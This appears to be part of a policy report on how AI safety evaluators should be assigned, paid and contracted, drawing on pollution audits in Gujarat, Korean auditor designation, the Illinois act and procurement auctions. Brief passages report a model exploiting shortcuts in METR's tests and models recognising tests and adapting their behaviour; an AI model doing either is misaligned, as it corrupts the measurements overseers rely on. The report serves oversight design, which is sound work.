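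### From five hundred factories to six developers

The Gujarat result is strong evidence that assigning auditors, paying them decently and checking their work can together make a corrupt audit market fairly honest within two years. How well this applies to AI depends on a few differences between the two markets.

The most obvious difference is size. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in the second, and a random draw among that many is hard to predict or influence. If there are only three qualified AI evaluators and one has a conflict of interest, the draw is between two, and a developer could try to win over both in advance. It still couldn't reward one with the contract or punish it by hiring the other, and preventing that seems to be most of the benefit of random assignment.

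Evaluators' specific skills also matter more in AI than in pollution auditing. Any certified firm could measure the particles in a chimney, but an excellent cybersecurity team may be unable to judge biological risks. The regulator should therefore draw only from evaluators who can do the particular job, even if that leaves just two or three candidates.

A developer will also want the right to object to an evaluator, and it will sometimes have a good reason, such as the evaluator also working for a competitor. But a right to object can let the developer shop for a lenient evaluator again. If one of three evaluators is lenient, a random draw picks it a third of the time. If the developer may strike one name without giving a reason, the chance rises to a half, and with two strikes the developer is certain to get the lenient one. The regulator should hear specific objections and decide on them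 itself.

Pollution is also much easier to check than an AI model's capabilities. An engineer can take a second reading at the same pipe with the same equipment, but two competent evaluators may legitimately disagree about what a model can do. Paying AI evaluators based on how closely they agree with a second team could encourage them to give conventional answers instead of correct ones.

Better auditors can't help if a developer chooses to pay a fine rather than be audited. In Gujarat, about three in ten plants in the sample filed no audit in a given year, under both the old and new rules, even though the state could punish this by closing a plant and cutting off its water and electricity. Some of these plants had already closed, and others disputed that the law applied to them.

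### South Korea lets the regulator choose

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited firm hired its own auditor. South Korea has since come close to an exception for financial audits. Under its periodic designation scheme, which began to apply to company accounts in 2020, a listed company chooses its own auditor for six years and the Securities and Futures Commission designates one for the next three, though the company still pays.

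Between 2017 and 2021, the average audit fee rose by 84.1%, while the average time spent on an audit rose by 38.4%, from 1,553 hours to 2,149. Auditors were therefore charging about 30% more per hour. These figures come from a study that the Korean Accounting Association carried out for the financial regulator, which the newspaper Asia Economy obtained and reported in *Dimmed Accounting Reform* (2023).

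Designation can't explain all of that, because Korea introduced minimum audit hours and stricter audits of companies' internal controls at about the same time. But designated auditors' fees rose by about 45% in 2020 alone. Companies say designated auditors can charge more because their clients can't go elsewhere. Another possibility is that fees had been too low before, as they were in Gujarat. Evidence from the end of the three years fits both explanations. *Does Excellence in Corporate Governance Restrain Audit Fee Discounting* (2025) finds that fees dropped significantly when companies could choose their auditors again in 2023, though less at companies with an audit committee on the board.

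It is much harder to say whether the audits improved. Researchers can't repeat a financial audit as easily as a pollution reading, so they look at signs in the accounts. A common one is discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement, where a figure close to zero suggests that the auditor kept managers in check. The Korean Accounting Association's study saw some improvement on this measure but reached no clear conclusion. Academic studies of designation disagree:

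- Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, examined an older scheme in which the regulator designated auditors only for selected companies. They compared the same companies with and without a designated auditor and found no gain in quality, and not even longer hours.
- *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) concludes more hopefully that designation may help at companies that try to manage their earnings.
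- Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, associate the current scheme with better reporting, measured mainly by how much companies smooth their profits from year to year.
- *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* (2025) finds that quality rose when designation began and fell when it ended. But designated auditors did no better than freely chosen ones who had been with their client for equally long, except where they put in more effort.

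That last comparison casts doubt on whether Korea's gains came from the regulator's choice itself. A new auditor and longer audit hours could explain much of the improvement, and a company could in principle have both without the regulator designating its auditor.

The choice of auditor may still matter despite the Korean result. Korean auditors already faced sanctions for bad work, so there may have been less leniency to remove than in Gujarat, where auditors were inventing data. The measures are also crude enough to miss a real effect. Nobody knows how lenient developer-chosen AI evaluators are, so it's unclear whether Korea or Gujarat is the better guide for AI.

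If a regulator chooses the evaluator but leaves it to negotiate its fee with the client, the evaluator has a small monopoly, because the client can't hire anyone else. Whoever assigns the evaluator should therefore also set the fee, or at least a formula for it, as Gujarat did.

Korea has kept the scheme but relaxed it for some companies and tightened it for others. Asia Economy reports that since May 2025 companies with excellent audit governance can apply to defer designation for three years, and KT&G, KB Financial Group and Hyundai Motor Securities were granted deferrals in September. The average audit of a listed company fell from 2,458 hours in 2022 to 2,348 in 2025, which worried the regulator because firms were competing for clients again. The regulator will now inspect audits with unusually short hours first and extend designation to large unlisted companies after embezzlement or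 repeated changes of ownership, according to Asia Economy's *Companies with Shorter Audit Input Hours to Be Prioritized for Inspection* (2026).

### Fixed terms and compulsory rotation

An evaluator on a one-year contract faces pressure every year to win renewal. Two rules can ease that pressure. Compulsory rotation limits how many years in a row an evaluator may serve the same client. A fixed non-renewable term also sets a limit, but it guarantees the evaluator all of those years, so the client can't drop the evaluator after an unwelcome report.

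The guaranteed term is important because rotation without one mostly moves clients among evaluators who are all still trying to please them. Gujarat limited auditors to three years with a plant, but false reports were still widespread. A plant could replace a strict auditor after one year, and an auditor who reached the limit could use its reputation for leniency to win a nearby plant as a client.

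The main objection to changing evaluators is that each new one has to learn about the developer from scratch. How much this adds to the cost depends heavily on the length of the term. In the invented example used earlier for low-balling, an evaluator's first audit of a developer costs €300,000 and each later one €200,000. Over six years, a single evaluator costs 300,000 + 5 × 200,000 = €1.3 million. Two evaluators serving three years each cost €1.4 million in total, about 8% more. A new evaluator every year costs €1.8 million, or 38% more. The auditors studied by Duflo and colleagues needed only a day per visit, but the paper suggests terms of more than a year where the auditor must first get to know the client.

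A newcomer may also do worse work. Choi, Lim and Mali (2017), in *Mandatory audit firm rotation and Big4 effect on audit quality*, found lower audit quality at Korean companies that had to change their audit firm than at companies that only had to change the partner in charge. Longer relationships generally went with better audits. Korean companies under designation have complained of disputes between outgoing and incoming auditors and of unreasonable demands for documents, as Asia Economy's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies* reports. (The same article has foreign investment banks and domestic pension funds praising the scheme, but they don't have to find the documents.)

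After Enron, the United States considered requiring companies to rotate their financial auditors. Three former Securities and Exchange Commission chairmen testified in favour, but Congress left the requirement out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

Replacing only the person in charge, rather than the whole organisation, is a cheaper compromise. The evaluator keeps its test software and its knowledge of the developer, and no individual's career depends on one client for too long. But the organisation's managers still want to keep the contract, so this does little to prevent leniency that comes from them. It would also be hard for a small AI evaluator, which may have only one person able to lead a given kind of test.

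Rotation also has a benefit before the auditor changes. In the Korean Accounting Association's study, discretionary accruals fell in the year before designation, perhaps because companies and their auditors knew that a new auditor would soon review their work. The companies used this to argue that the improvement comes from replacing the auditor rather than from designation. If they are right, that supports fixed terms regardless of who chooses the auditor.

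For frontier AI, a guaranteed term of about three years seems a reasonable starting point. Much of what an evaluator learns about a model will be out of date by then, but its understanding of the developer's internal systems will still be useful, so the contract can require it to pass its notes and test software to the next evaluator. The contract should also bar the evaluator from taking other paid work from the developer for a few years afterwards, because otherwise a consulting contract could replace renewal as the reward for leniency.

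### What Illinois requires from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly chose the auditee-pays model with disclosure. From 1 January 2028, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires each large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". A large frontier developer has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. A developer that meets this definition later has 90 days before the duty begins.

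Under the act, a developer may not retain an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

These rules are worth having because together they bar an auditor from owning shares in the developer or earning a bonus for a clean report. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether the term covers a consulting contract or a large gift of free model use. It can hardly cover the audit fee, which the act allows, or the hope of earning the same fee next year. An auditor can therefore fully comply and still have a commercial reason to keep the developer happy.

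The developer also controls most of the process around the audit. It picks the auditor, negotiates the contract and receives the report, then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe and justify what it removes. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. No public body approves the auditor, and the act doesn't limit how long an auditor may serve or stop a developer from replacing one that wrote a harsh report. The developer also writes much of the standard it is audited against, because the auditor checks, among other things, whether the developer follows its own published safety framework.

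Illinois has neither the auditor certification nor the three-year limit that Gujarat had before the experiment, but it requires much more disclosure. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, describe the methods and the information reviewed, and disclose any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must also sign it, which ties their reputation to the work. That may matter more in a field this small than it did among Indian laboratories.

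The act also gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking, but it can't refuse access. This is probably the most valuable clause for anyone who wants to change the rest, because a state-appointed auditor with the same legal right of access could see as much as one hired by the developer.

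A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and a thorough audit might well cost more. Most developers will presumably comply anyway, since breaking a safety law looks bad, but the penalty gives them little reason to choose a demanding auditor over an easy one.

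This may not be permanent. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed the law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed any state regulation of AI developers. The act also lets a developer comply through a federal law instead, if the state agency has recognised that law, including its requirement for independent audits, as at least equivalent.

### Who could pay instead

Illinois already requires every large frontier developer to pay the state agency its share of the cost of administering the act. An amendment could extend this levy to cover auditors' fees and have the agency appoint the auditors. Developers would still pay for their audits but would no longer choose who conducts them.

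Suppose six developers each need one audit a year, at $3 million per audit (the figures are invented). The fund would need $18 million a year. It could charge developers in proportion to their revenue, so that auditing an unusually complicated model doesn't bankrupt a small developer. The fund's managers would assign each developer an evaluator for three years at a published fee and send each report to the regulator and the developer on the same day.

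A levy also has weaknesses. The pool in Gujarat held money that the researchers had raised for the study, so no plant had a reason to lobby against it. With a permanent fund, companies could lobby every year to cut the budget, which would weaken every audit at once. If developers sit on the fund's board, evaluators will still want to please them as a group. And a manager who has to defend spending to a legislature may take the lowest bid, which would make evaluators compete on price instead of leniency. A legislature can reduce these risks by fixing the levy for several years and keeping developers off the board.

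Insurers are an attractive alternative because they lose money when an evaluator misses a problem. American fire insurers first funded Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing organisation, in the 1890s because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they had insured. An insurer that covers damage caused by an AI model has a similar reason to want a rigorous test, and it can charge a careless developer more.

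An insurer has a financial reason to prevent losses only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost $50 billion, and the policy pays out at most $500 million. The expected loss to everyone is $50 million, but the insurer's share is only $500,000, and it would be foolish to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. The Illinois act covers this kind of risk, where a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The act gives injured people no right to sue under it, so it adds little to what an insurer might have to pay. Insurers could do well at commissioning tests for ordinary, frequent harms, such as a customer-service agent that gives away refunds, but somebody else has to pay for testing for catastrophes.

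### Government testers and evaluators inside the company

Government staff who test models themselves, as Britain's AISI does, have no client to keep and can see classified information about threats.

Gujarat is also a warning about relying on public testers. The court ordered private audits because the board's own inspections weren't enforcing the standards. The board had some 20,000 plants to monitor and, according to 3ie, too few staff. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so a public body wouldn't need many testers, but it would need people whom those developers want to hire at much higher salaries. Public testers can also face political pressure, for example from a minister who has just announced a developer's new data centre and doesn't want a report that its latest model is dangerous.

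Private evaluators are easier to replace than a government institute when they do badly, and several of them will probably try a wider range of methods than one institute would. A combination is therefore appealing, with private evaluators doing most of the testing and a smaller government team assigning the work, repeating some of it and keeping the tests that need classified knowledge. The European Commission already chooses and pays private specialists under its contract with the FAR.AI consortium, although for its own supervision rather than for a developer's audit.

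The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give insurers a larger stake. As of early December 2026, it had one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it passed immediately, the evaluators wouldn't arrive until after the first Illinois audits are due.

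An evaluator who works at the developer's offices all year can see things that an annual auditor or a pre-release tester will miss, especially models that only the developer's own staff use. Nobody has to renegotiate access before each test, and the developer can't squeeze the work into the last week before a launch. But evaluators who work alongside the staff they are checking tend to adopt their point of view, and may start to think about joining the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors to other power plants after some years for this reason. Evaluators embedded at AI companies would need the same rule, along with a ban on joining the company soon afterwards. They would also need outside colleagues to repeat some of their tests, because a government salary removes the pressure to win the next contract but not the influence of working with the company's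 staff every day.

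## Why the lowest bid can select the worst evaluator

A buyer other than the developer still has to choose among evaluators, and public bodies often choose the lowest bidder. In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) studied markets in which each supplier knows the quality of its own work and the buyer doesn't, and found that auctions in such markets are frequently inefficient. A working-paper version makes the stronger claim that giving the contract to the lowest bidder typically gets the buyer the lowest-quality object.

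### An auction for work worth three times its cost

Suppose evaluators' costs are spread evenly between zero and €1 million, and each evaluator's work is worth three times its cost (the figures are invented). Each evaluator knows its own cost, c, but the buyer doesn't, and can't check the quality of the work afterwards.

The buyer holds an auction in which the lowest bidder wins and is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid. Evaluators then have no reason to bid anything except their true cost, because a bid affects whether they win but not how much they are paid.

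With n bidders, the lowest cost averages 1/(n + 1) million euros and the second lowest averages 2/(n + 1) million. The buyer pays the second-lowest cost for work worth 3/(n + 1) million on average, and so gains 1/(n + 1) million. With five bidders, the buyer pays €333,000 for work worth €500,000, a gain of €167,000. With nine bidders, the gain is only €100,000, because adding bidders lowers the value of the winner's work by more than it lowers the price.

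Now suppose the buyer picks one evaluator at random and offers it €1 million. Any evaluator will accept, since none has higher costs. The work is worth €1.5 million on average, so the buyer gains €500,000. A lower offer would reduce the gain. At €500,000, for example, only the cheaper half would accept, and their work would be worth €750,000 on average, leaving a gain of €250,000.

The auction picks the evaluator whose work is worth the least after subtracting its cost. Work that costs c is worth 3c, so the difference is 3c − c = 2c, which is smallest for the cheapest bidder.

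All this depends on the link between cost and quality. If the work is worth €1.5 million no matter who does it, the buyer should want the cheapest evaluator, and more bidders help. The table shows the buyer's average gain with and without this link.

| How the buyer chooses | Work worth three times its cost | Work always worth €1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Auction with 2 bidders | €333,000 | €833,000 |
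| Auction with 5 bidders | €167,000 | €1,167,000 |
| Auction with 9 bidders | €100,000 | €1,300,000 |
| Offer of €1 million to a random evaluator | €500,000 | €500,000 |

Most real markets are somewhere in between. Suppose the work is worth a + bc, so that each extra euro of cost adds b euros of value. The auction then leaves the buyer a + (b − 2)/(n + 1) on average, and the €1 million offer leaves a + (b − 2)/2. The auction is better if b is less than 2, and the fixed offer is better if b is more than 2. (The threshold is exactly 2 only because costs are spread evenly in this example.)

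An auction can still be the buyer's best choice when costlier evaluators are better. If €100,000 of extra cost adds only €150,000 of value, the buyer should hold the auction because it saves more through competition than it loses in quality.

The value of b depends on why one AI evaluator costs more than another. Extra weeks of skilled work and a bigger computing budget probably add a lot of value in a search for a rare danger. Expensive offices and bad project management add nothing. An evaluator that has already built software for a particular test may be both cheaper and better than its rivals. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect, and a buyer could reasonably expect it to differ between kinds of test.

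### Why the buyer can't just favour higher bids

If the cheapest evaluators are the worst, favoring higher bids won't screen them out, because a quick evaluator with costs of €100,000 can copy the bid of a thorough one with costs of €400,000. If the higher bid had a better chance of winning, both would submit it, and the quick evaluator would make €300,000 more profit from the contract.

Therefore, no rule based only on prices can give costly evaluators better odds than cheap ones. At best, it can give them equal odds, as a random draw does. To do better, the buyer needs information about quality from a source other than price.

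Manelli and Vincent found that the best method is often to make suppliers take-it-or-leave-it offers one at a time, in a set order, until one accepts. A buyer could base the order on what it knows about the evaluators, such as their published work. If the buyer is a public body, this can look like favouritism, whereas anyone can verify that the lowest bid won.

### A floor price and a lottery

Lopomo, Persico and Villa, in *Optimal Procurement With Quality Concerns*, designed an auction that keeps some price competition but gives the very cheapest bidders no advantage. The buyer announces a floor price, and the outcome depends on how many bids are at or below it:

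- If there are none, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, as in an ordinary auction.
- If there is one, that bidder wins and receives the lowest of its rivals' bids.
- If there are several, a lottery among them decides the winner, who receives the floor price.

With a floor of €400,000, for example, bidders at €150,000, €250,000 and €380,000 would each have a one-in-three chance of winning the contract at €400,000, and a bidder at €500,000 would have none. The first bidder gains nothing by bidding €230,000 less than the third. Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You're Concerned about Quality* (2024) describes a simpler version, in which the buyer rejects any bid below the floor.

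If the work is always worth three times its cost, the best floor is €1 million, which makes the auction equivalent to offering €1 million to a random evaluator. The floor is more useful when quality rises with cost only up to a point. Suppose the work is worth three times its cost up to a cost of €500,000, and stays at €1.5 million after that because further spending doesn't improve the testing. With five bidders, the value of the work exceeds the price by about €159,000 on average in an ordinary auction, €125,000 with a €1 million offer to a random evaluator, and about €274,000 in an auction with a €600,000 floor. That floor gives reasonably thorough evaluators a fair chance against very cheap ones, while the most expensive still almost never win.

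The buyer has to know roughly where quality stops rising in order to set the floor well. If the floor is too high, the buyer overpays, and if it is too low, poor evaluators keep their advantage. An evaluator that is cheap because it is efficient also has to enter the lottery with the rest. *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, arrives at a broader family of auctions in which the buyer accepts only bids that fall within set intervals.

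A more serious limitation for AI evaluation is that these models treat quality as a fixed trait of the supplier. A real evaluator that wins €600,000 in the lottery can still do only €100,000 worth of work and keep the difference. A floor therefore gives thorough evaluators a chance to win, but it doesn't ensure that whoever wins will do thorough work.

### Turin's cheaper roads

Lopomo and colleagues also applied their model to Italian public contracts. Italy is a good place to study awarding contracts to the lowest bidder because, for a few years, the city of Turin and its county did this for small public works while similar places couldn't. Contracts below about €5 million were usually awarded through an average-bid auction, which automatically excludes the steepest discounts. Turin abandoned that rule in January 2003 after a collusion case, and the county followed two months later. The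 central government challenged both decisions in court, which kept other authorities from copying them until 2006.

*Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis 2013) compared simple works contracts, mostly for roads, in Turin with those of similar authorities elsewhere. In Turin, the switch increased the winning discount by about 13% of the reserve price (the most the buyer is willing to pay), or roughly €180,000 per contract. But cost overruns also grew by about 6% of the reserve price, and delays by 28% of the planned duration. Contractors thus took back between a third and a half of the initial saving.

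The county's discounts grew less than the city's, by about 8% of the reserve price. Its overruns and delays grew about a third as much as the city's, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The county seems to have checked low bids more carefully. The time between opening the bids and naming a winner rose by 35 to 59 days there, compared with 24 to 34 days in the city.

On cost alone, the switch was probably a success. The final cost of a contract fell by around €80,000 to €100,000, even after overruns, while Decarolis estimates that two engineers working through the longest extra delay would cost about €19,000.

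The evidence that performance got worse is also weaker than the evidence on price. The effects on overruns and delays lost statistical significance when Decarolis allowed for separate trends in each authority, and the data contain no direct measure of road quality. But an older study by Cameron, which Decarolis cites, covered 93 long-term power contracts in five US states and found that lowest-price auctions raised the probability of a breach of contract by 50% compared with negotiation.

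Decarolis couldn't establish why the cheapest contractors did worse. A firm with little to lose by walking away can bid low and demand more money later. Any firm can cut corners once it has the contract. Or the winner may be the bidder that underestimated the job most, which economists call the winner's curse. The winner's curse seems likely in AI evaluation, because it is hard to predict how much computing a new model will need before its results stop improving.

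Awarding contracts to the lowest bidder could do more harm in AI evaluation than in roadworks, because a buyer is less likely to notice an incomplete search for problems than an unfinished road.

Two studies of auctions that consider more than price suggest that competition needn't lower quality. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, studied a buyer that moved from price-only auctions to ones that also counted suppliers' past performance. Compliance with safety and quality standards rose from 25% to 90% of the items checked, at virtually no extra cost. The buyer introduced a system for rating suppliers at the same time, so the new award rule may not explain all of the improvement. Tunca, Wu and Zhong (2014) studied auctions for legal services, which are closer to auditing. The buyer hadn't committed to a formula for choosing the winner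 and could take quality into account. They found that such auctions could save buyers substantial sums without compromising quality.

### What American public bodies got for their money

The closest evidence on audits comes from the United States in the 1980s. States, cities, colleges and other bodies that received federal money had to get an audit of how they spent it, and they often hired an accounting firm themselves. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, wanted to know whether the audits were any good.

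GAO's *CPA Audit Quality* (1986) concluded that 34% of the audits it examined failed to meet professional standards satisfactorily, and more than half of those had severe violations. Most commonly, auditors did too little testing of legal compliance and internal controls, or showed too little evidence of it. GAO examined 120 audits chosen at random, according to the AICPA, the accountants' professional body.

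GAO then asked whether the way a public body had bought its audit was related to the quality. It sent questionnaires to 210 bodies whose audits federal inspectors had already reviewed, and about 70% replied. With a panel of experts, GAO defined four elements of good buying practice:

- The buyer tried to find at least two firms that might bid.
- It told bidders enough about the job, such as the period and the auditing standards.
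- It considered at least three factors besides cost, including the firm's experience, its staff or its approach to the work.
- It had an adequate written agreement with the winner.

GAO's *CPA Audit Quality* (1987) reports that 46% of audits were unacceptable when the buyer had missed at least one of four procurement elements, compared with 17% when it had met all four. Buyers that hadn't properly considered factors besides cost got an unacceptable audit nearly half the time, compared with 23% of the time for those that had. Competition was also associated with better audits. Only 21% were unacceptable when the buyer had looked for at least two firms, compared with well over half when it hadn't. These findings are evidence for having firms compete, but on more than price.

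In one of GAO's cases, a small housing authority in Georgia chose its auditor on price. It sent five firms a standard form with a space for the price and no request for qualifications. Two firms replied, the cheaper one won, and federal inspectors found its audit unacceptable in many areas. The accountant later told GAO that he probably wouldn't have won if experience had counted, because he didn't know much about auditing housing authorities.

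Asking bidders about quality evidently achieves little if the buyer then ignores the answers. A state human services department in the Denver region asked for qualifications, staff résumés, references and a proposed approach, but seems to have chosen among its five bids almost entirely on cost. The audit cost about $25,200, and the inspectors said the low bid hadn't allowed for enough hours of work. They released the audit report more than 15 months after its date and recommended that federal users not rely on it.

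GAO's figures are correlations, and contract size may explain part of them. Only 12% of buyers paying less than $1,000 for an audit met all four criteria, compared with 82% of those paying more than $75,000. Small audits also tended to go to small accounting firms, which had more trouble meeting professional standards anyway.

These public bodies were buying audits of themselves, which also complicates applying the results to AI. Some may have wanted a lenient auditor as well as a cheap one. A junior college in Pennsylvania was satisfied with the firm it had used for over 15 years, but inspectors found the firm's audit unacceptable. Leniency therefore probably accounts for some of the 46%, and GAO's four elements would help an honest buyer more than they would correct this problem.

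Audits can also suffer when an existing client pushes down the fee. Ettredge and co-authors (2014) linked pressure on audit fees to misstatements in company accounts. The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, since a company short of money has reasons both to bargain over the fee and to make its accounts look better. Still, it gives buyers of AI evaluations a reason not to demand a discount every year from an evaluator whose work they can't check.

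### The US rules on lowest-price award

In the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress limited when civilian federal agencies can award contracts on the basis of lowest price. The limits have survived a rewrite, begun in 2025, of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchases.

The rewritten text appears in the Department of Energy's *Part 15* (2026). Under the method known as "lowest price technically acceptable", an agency sets minimum requirements and buys from the cheapest bidder that meets them. A bidder gets no credit for doing more. Agencies outside the Defense Department may use the method only if all of these are true:

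- The agency can describe its minimum requirements clearly and comprehensively.
- Work above the minimum would have little or no value to it.
- Choosing between the technical proposals takes little or no subjective judgement.
- The agency is highly confident that reading every technical proposal wouldn't reveal anything of extra value.
- The lowest price reflects the total cost, including operation and support.
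- The contracting officer records why the method is justified.

Even then, agencies must avoid it "to the maximum extent practicable" when mainly buying audit services, cybersecurity services or other knowledge-based professional services. The text doesn't mention AI evaluation, but an open-ended search for dangerous capabilities surely belongs in the last group. Such a search would also fail the second condition, because the agency would gain a lot from an evaluator that searched harder than the minimum. The Defense Department sets its own limits in *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026).

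The FAR rewrite isn't finished. Virtually all agencies have adopted the model text as a temporary departure from the old rules. The OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first batch of formal proposals in June 2026, and the proposal for this part of the FAR followed on 18 September. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, comments were due by 19 October and the proposal gives no date for a final rule. A buyer should check which version its agency is using.

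The new text also describes a method that suits AI evaluation much better. The agency ranks the proposals on quality alone, then checks whether the price of the best one is "fair and reasonable". If it is, that bidder wins, and if not, the agency moves to the second best. This resembles Manelli and Vincent's sequence of offers, except that the supplier names the price. But a bidder who expects to rank first can ask for the highest price the agency will still consider fair, so the agency needs its own estimate of what the work should cost.

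An agency can follow these rules and still let price dominate, because the FAR lets it trade quality against price and announce in advance that quality is "significantly less important". The rules also cover only the federal government's own purchases, so they don't prevent a developer that hires its auditor under the Illinois act from taking the lowest bid.

### Questioning a bid that looks too low

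A very low bid can come from an efficient evaluator, a careless one, or one that has misunderstood the job. The buyer should ask the bidder to explain the price before deciding which of these applies. Automatically rejecting bids below a cut-off is simpler, but it would also exclude efficient evaluators, and Italy's version encouraged bidders to collude.

Italian rules from 2006 set out a fair procedure for questioning a doubtful bid. The firm had at least 15 days to justify its bid in writing. If the buyer's engineers still had objections, the firm got at least five days to answer them, and then at least three days' notice of a meeting. A buyer of an AI evaluation could follow the same steps and ask about staff time and computing.

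Before the tender opens, the buyer should write down its own cost estimate and a threshold, say 30% below that estimate, under which it will question any bid. Publishing the threshold protects evaluators from a buyer who might use these questions to get rid of a team it doesn't like.

The buyer can then compare the price with what the bidder promises. Suppose an evaluator bids €150,000 and promises 200 test tasks with ten attempts at each, using 10 million tokens per attempt. That is 20 billion tokens, which would cost €100,000 at €5 per million (again, an invented price). The remaining €50,000 would pay for 50 days of staff time at €1,000 a day. If the staff spent all of those eight-hour days reading the 2,000 transcripts, they would have 12 minutes for each and no time to design the tests or write the report. Either the evaluator has a cheaper way to do the work or it won't do everything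 it promised.

An evaluator may have a good explanation for a low bid. It might already have the test software, use AI to sort the transcripts, or have a grant that covers part of the cost. Free tokens from the developer would also explain a low price, but they make the evaluator dependent on the company it is testing, so the buyer should find out about them anyway. Low-balling is a less reassuring explanation, and a claim to be very experienced doesn't explain the price at all.

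If the buyer accepts the explanation, it should write the promised staff days, token budget and transcript reviews into the contract. Otherwise the evaluator could give an impressive explanation and then do less work than it promised. If the explanation is inadequate, the buyer should reject the bid and record the reasons, because the evaluator may challenge the decision in court.

The people asking the questions have to understand the work. In GAO's survey, 66% of public bodies that involved an official with a financial background considered enough factors besides cost, compared with 36% of those that didn't. This expertise is expensive for a body that buys one evaluation a year. Between 2008 and 2011, Italy barred public bodies from using average-bid auctions for contracts above €1 million. Small public bodies complained that they didn't have the staff to check low bids properly, and Milan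 worried that the slower procedure would delay construction for its 2015 World Expo. The government then allowed average-bid auctions for these contracts again.

Decarolis suggests that a county or regional office could check bids for many small buyers. US states that commission AI evaluations could share a team to do the same. But the team would have to be independent of the bidders, which will be awkward in a field where many people have worked together.

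Careful checking also raises the winning bid, because firms that expect questions bid higher. Decarolis estimates that this reduces the initial saving by about a third. The higher price doesn't mean the tender has failed, because many of the lowest bids the buyer lost would have cost it more later.

### Tests that are safe to buy on price

Awarding a contract to the lowest bidder works when the result is worth the same whoever produces it. GAO accepted this for audits only when the buyer could define the service well enough to choose on price. In AI evaluation, the services that meet this condition are mostly reruns of existing tests.

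AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network is a possible example. A buyer could fix the version of the test, the software around the model, the number of attempts and the token budget, and ask several firms what they would charge to run the test on a new model. The contract would require complete logs. The buyer could rerun 5% of the attempts itself and refuse payment if its results differed from the firm's by clearly more than random variation would explain. An evaluator couldn't save much money by being careless without getting caught, and the buyer would gain little from hiring a more imaginative one.

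Even a fixed test takes some judgement to interpret. For example, it took human reviewers to catch the shortcuts GPT-5.4 exploited in METR's tests. A firm that won on price would have no reason to look for such shortcuts unless the contract paid for it. The buyer should therefore buy the review separately, from an evaluator chosen for quality.

A fixed test also gets less informative over time. Developers may train their models on similar tasks, and a token budget that was generous for last year's model may be too small for this year's. Somebody has to notice these problems and design a new test, and a buyer can't get that work by asking for the lowest price per run.

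## Specifying the work, screening bidders and choosing the form of payment

A buyer can't tell from the price how hard an evaluator will search for danger. The buyer therefore has to specify the usual, checkable features of a thorough search in both the tender and the contract. These don't guarantee good judgement, but they make it much harder to pass off a €100,000 evaluation as a €400,000 one.

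### What to put in the specification

**Access.** With black-box access, the shallowest kind, the evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Deeper access may include the model's reasoning, its internal workings, or a version without safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, asks for versions without safety filters to see what a model could do if somebody got around them. Apollo Research (2026) notes that models can distinguish tests from real use and adapt their behaviour, so outputs alone may mislead. The contract should list every model version, tool and setting the evaluator will get.

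A government buyer can't promise access that only the developer can give. It needs either a legal right to access or a separate agreement with the developer, preferably before bidders set their prices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that such an agreement cover access, security, and the evaluator's independence and legal protection.

**Time.** The contract should guarantee the evaluator a set number of working days with full access to a nearly final version of the model. If it only says that access starts "six weeks before release", a developer that hands over the model a month late leaves the evaluator with two weeks. If the buyer cannot delay the release, the report should at least state how many days the evaluator actually had.

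**Staff.** Bidders should name the people who will do the work and how many hours each will spend on it. Any replacement should need the buyer's approval, since a firm could otherwise win the contract by naming its best people and then assign the work to its newest. Hours are easy to check against time records, but they don't measure the quality of the work.

**Elicitation** is the effort an evaluator spends on drawing out a model's full ability, such as by improving the prompts, adding software tools or allowing more attempts. A fixed token budget is simple but may end the test while the score is still rising, so a stopping rule works better. For example, the evaluator could make 100 attempts at 10 million tokens each, then repeat the test with double the budget each time until two doublings in a row each add less than two percentage points to the success rate, or until the budget reaches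 160 million tokens per attempt. At an invented price of €5 per million tokens, the test would cost €35,000 if the score levelled off at once and €155,000 if the evaluator reached the token limit. Nobody knows the final cost in advance, which affects how the buyer should pay for the test.

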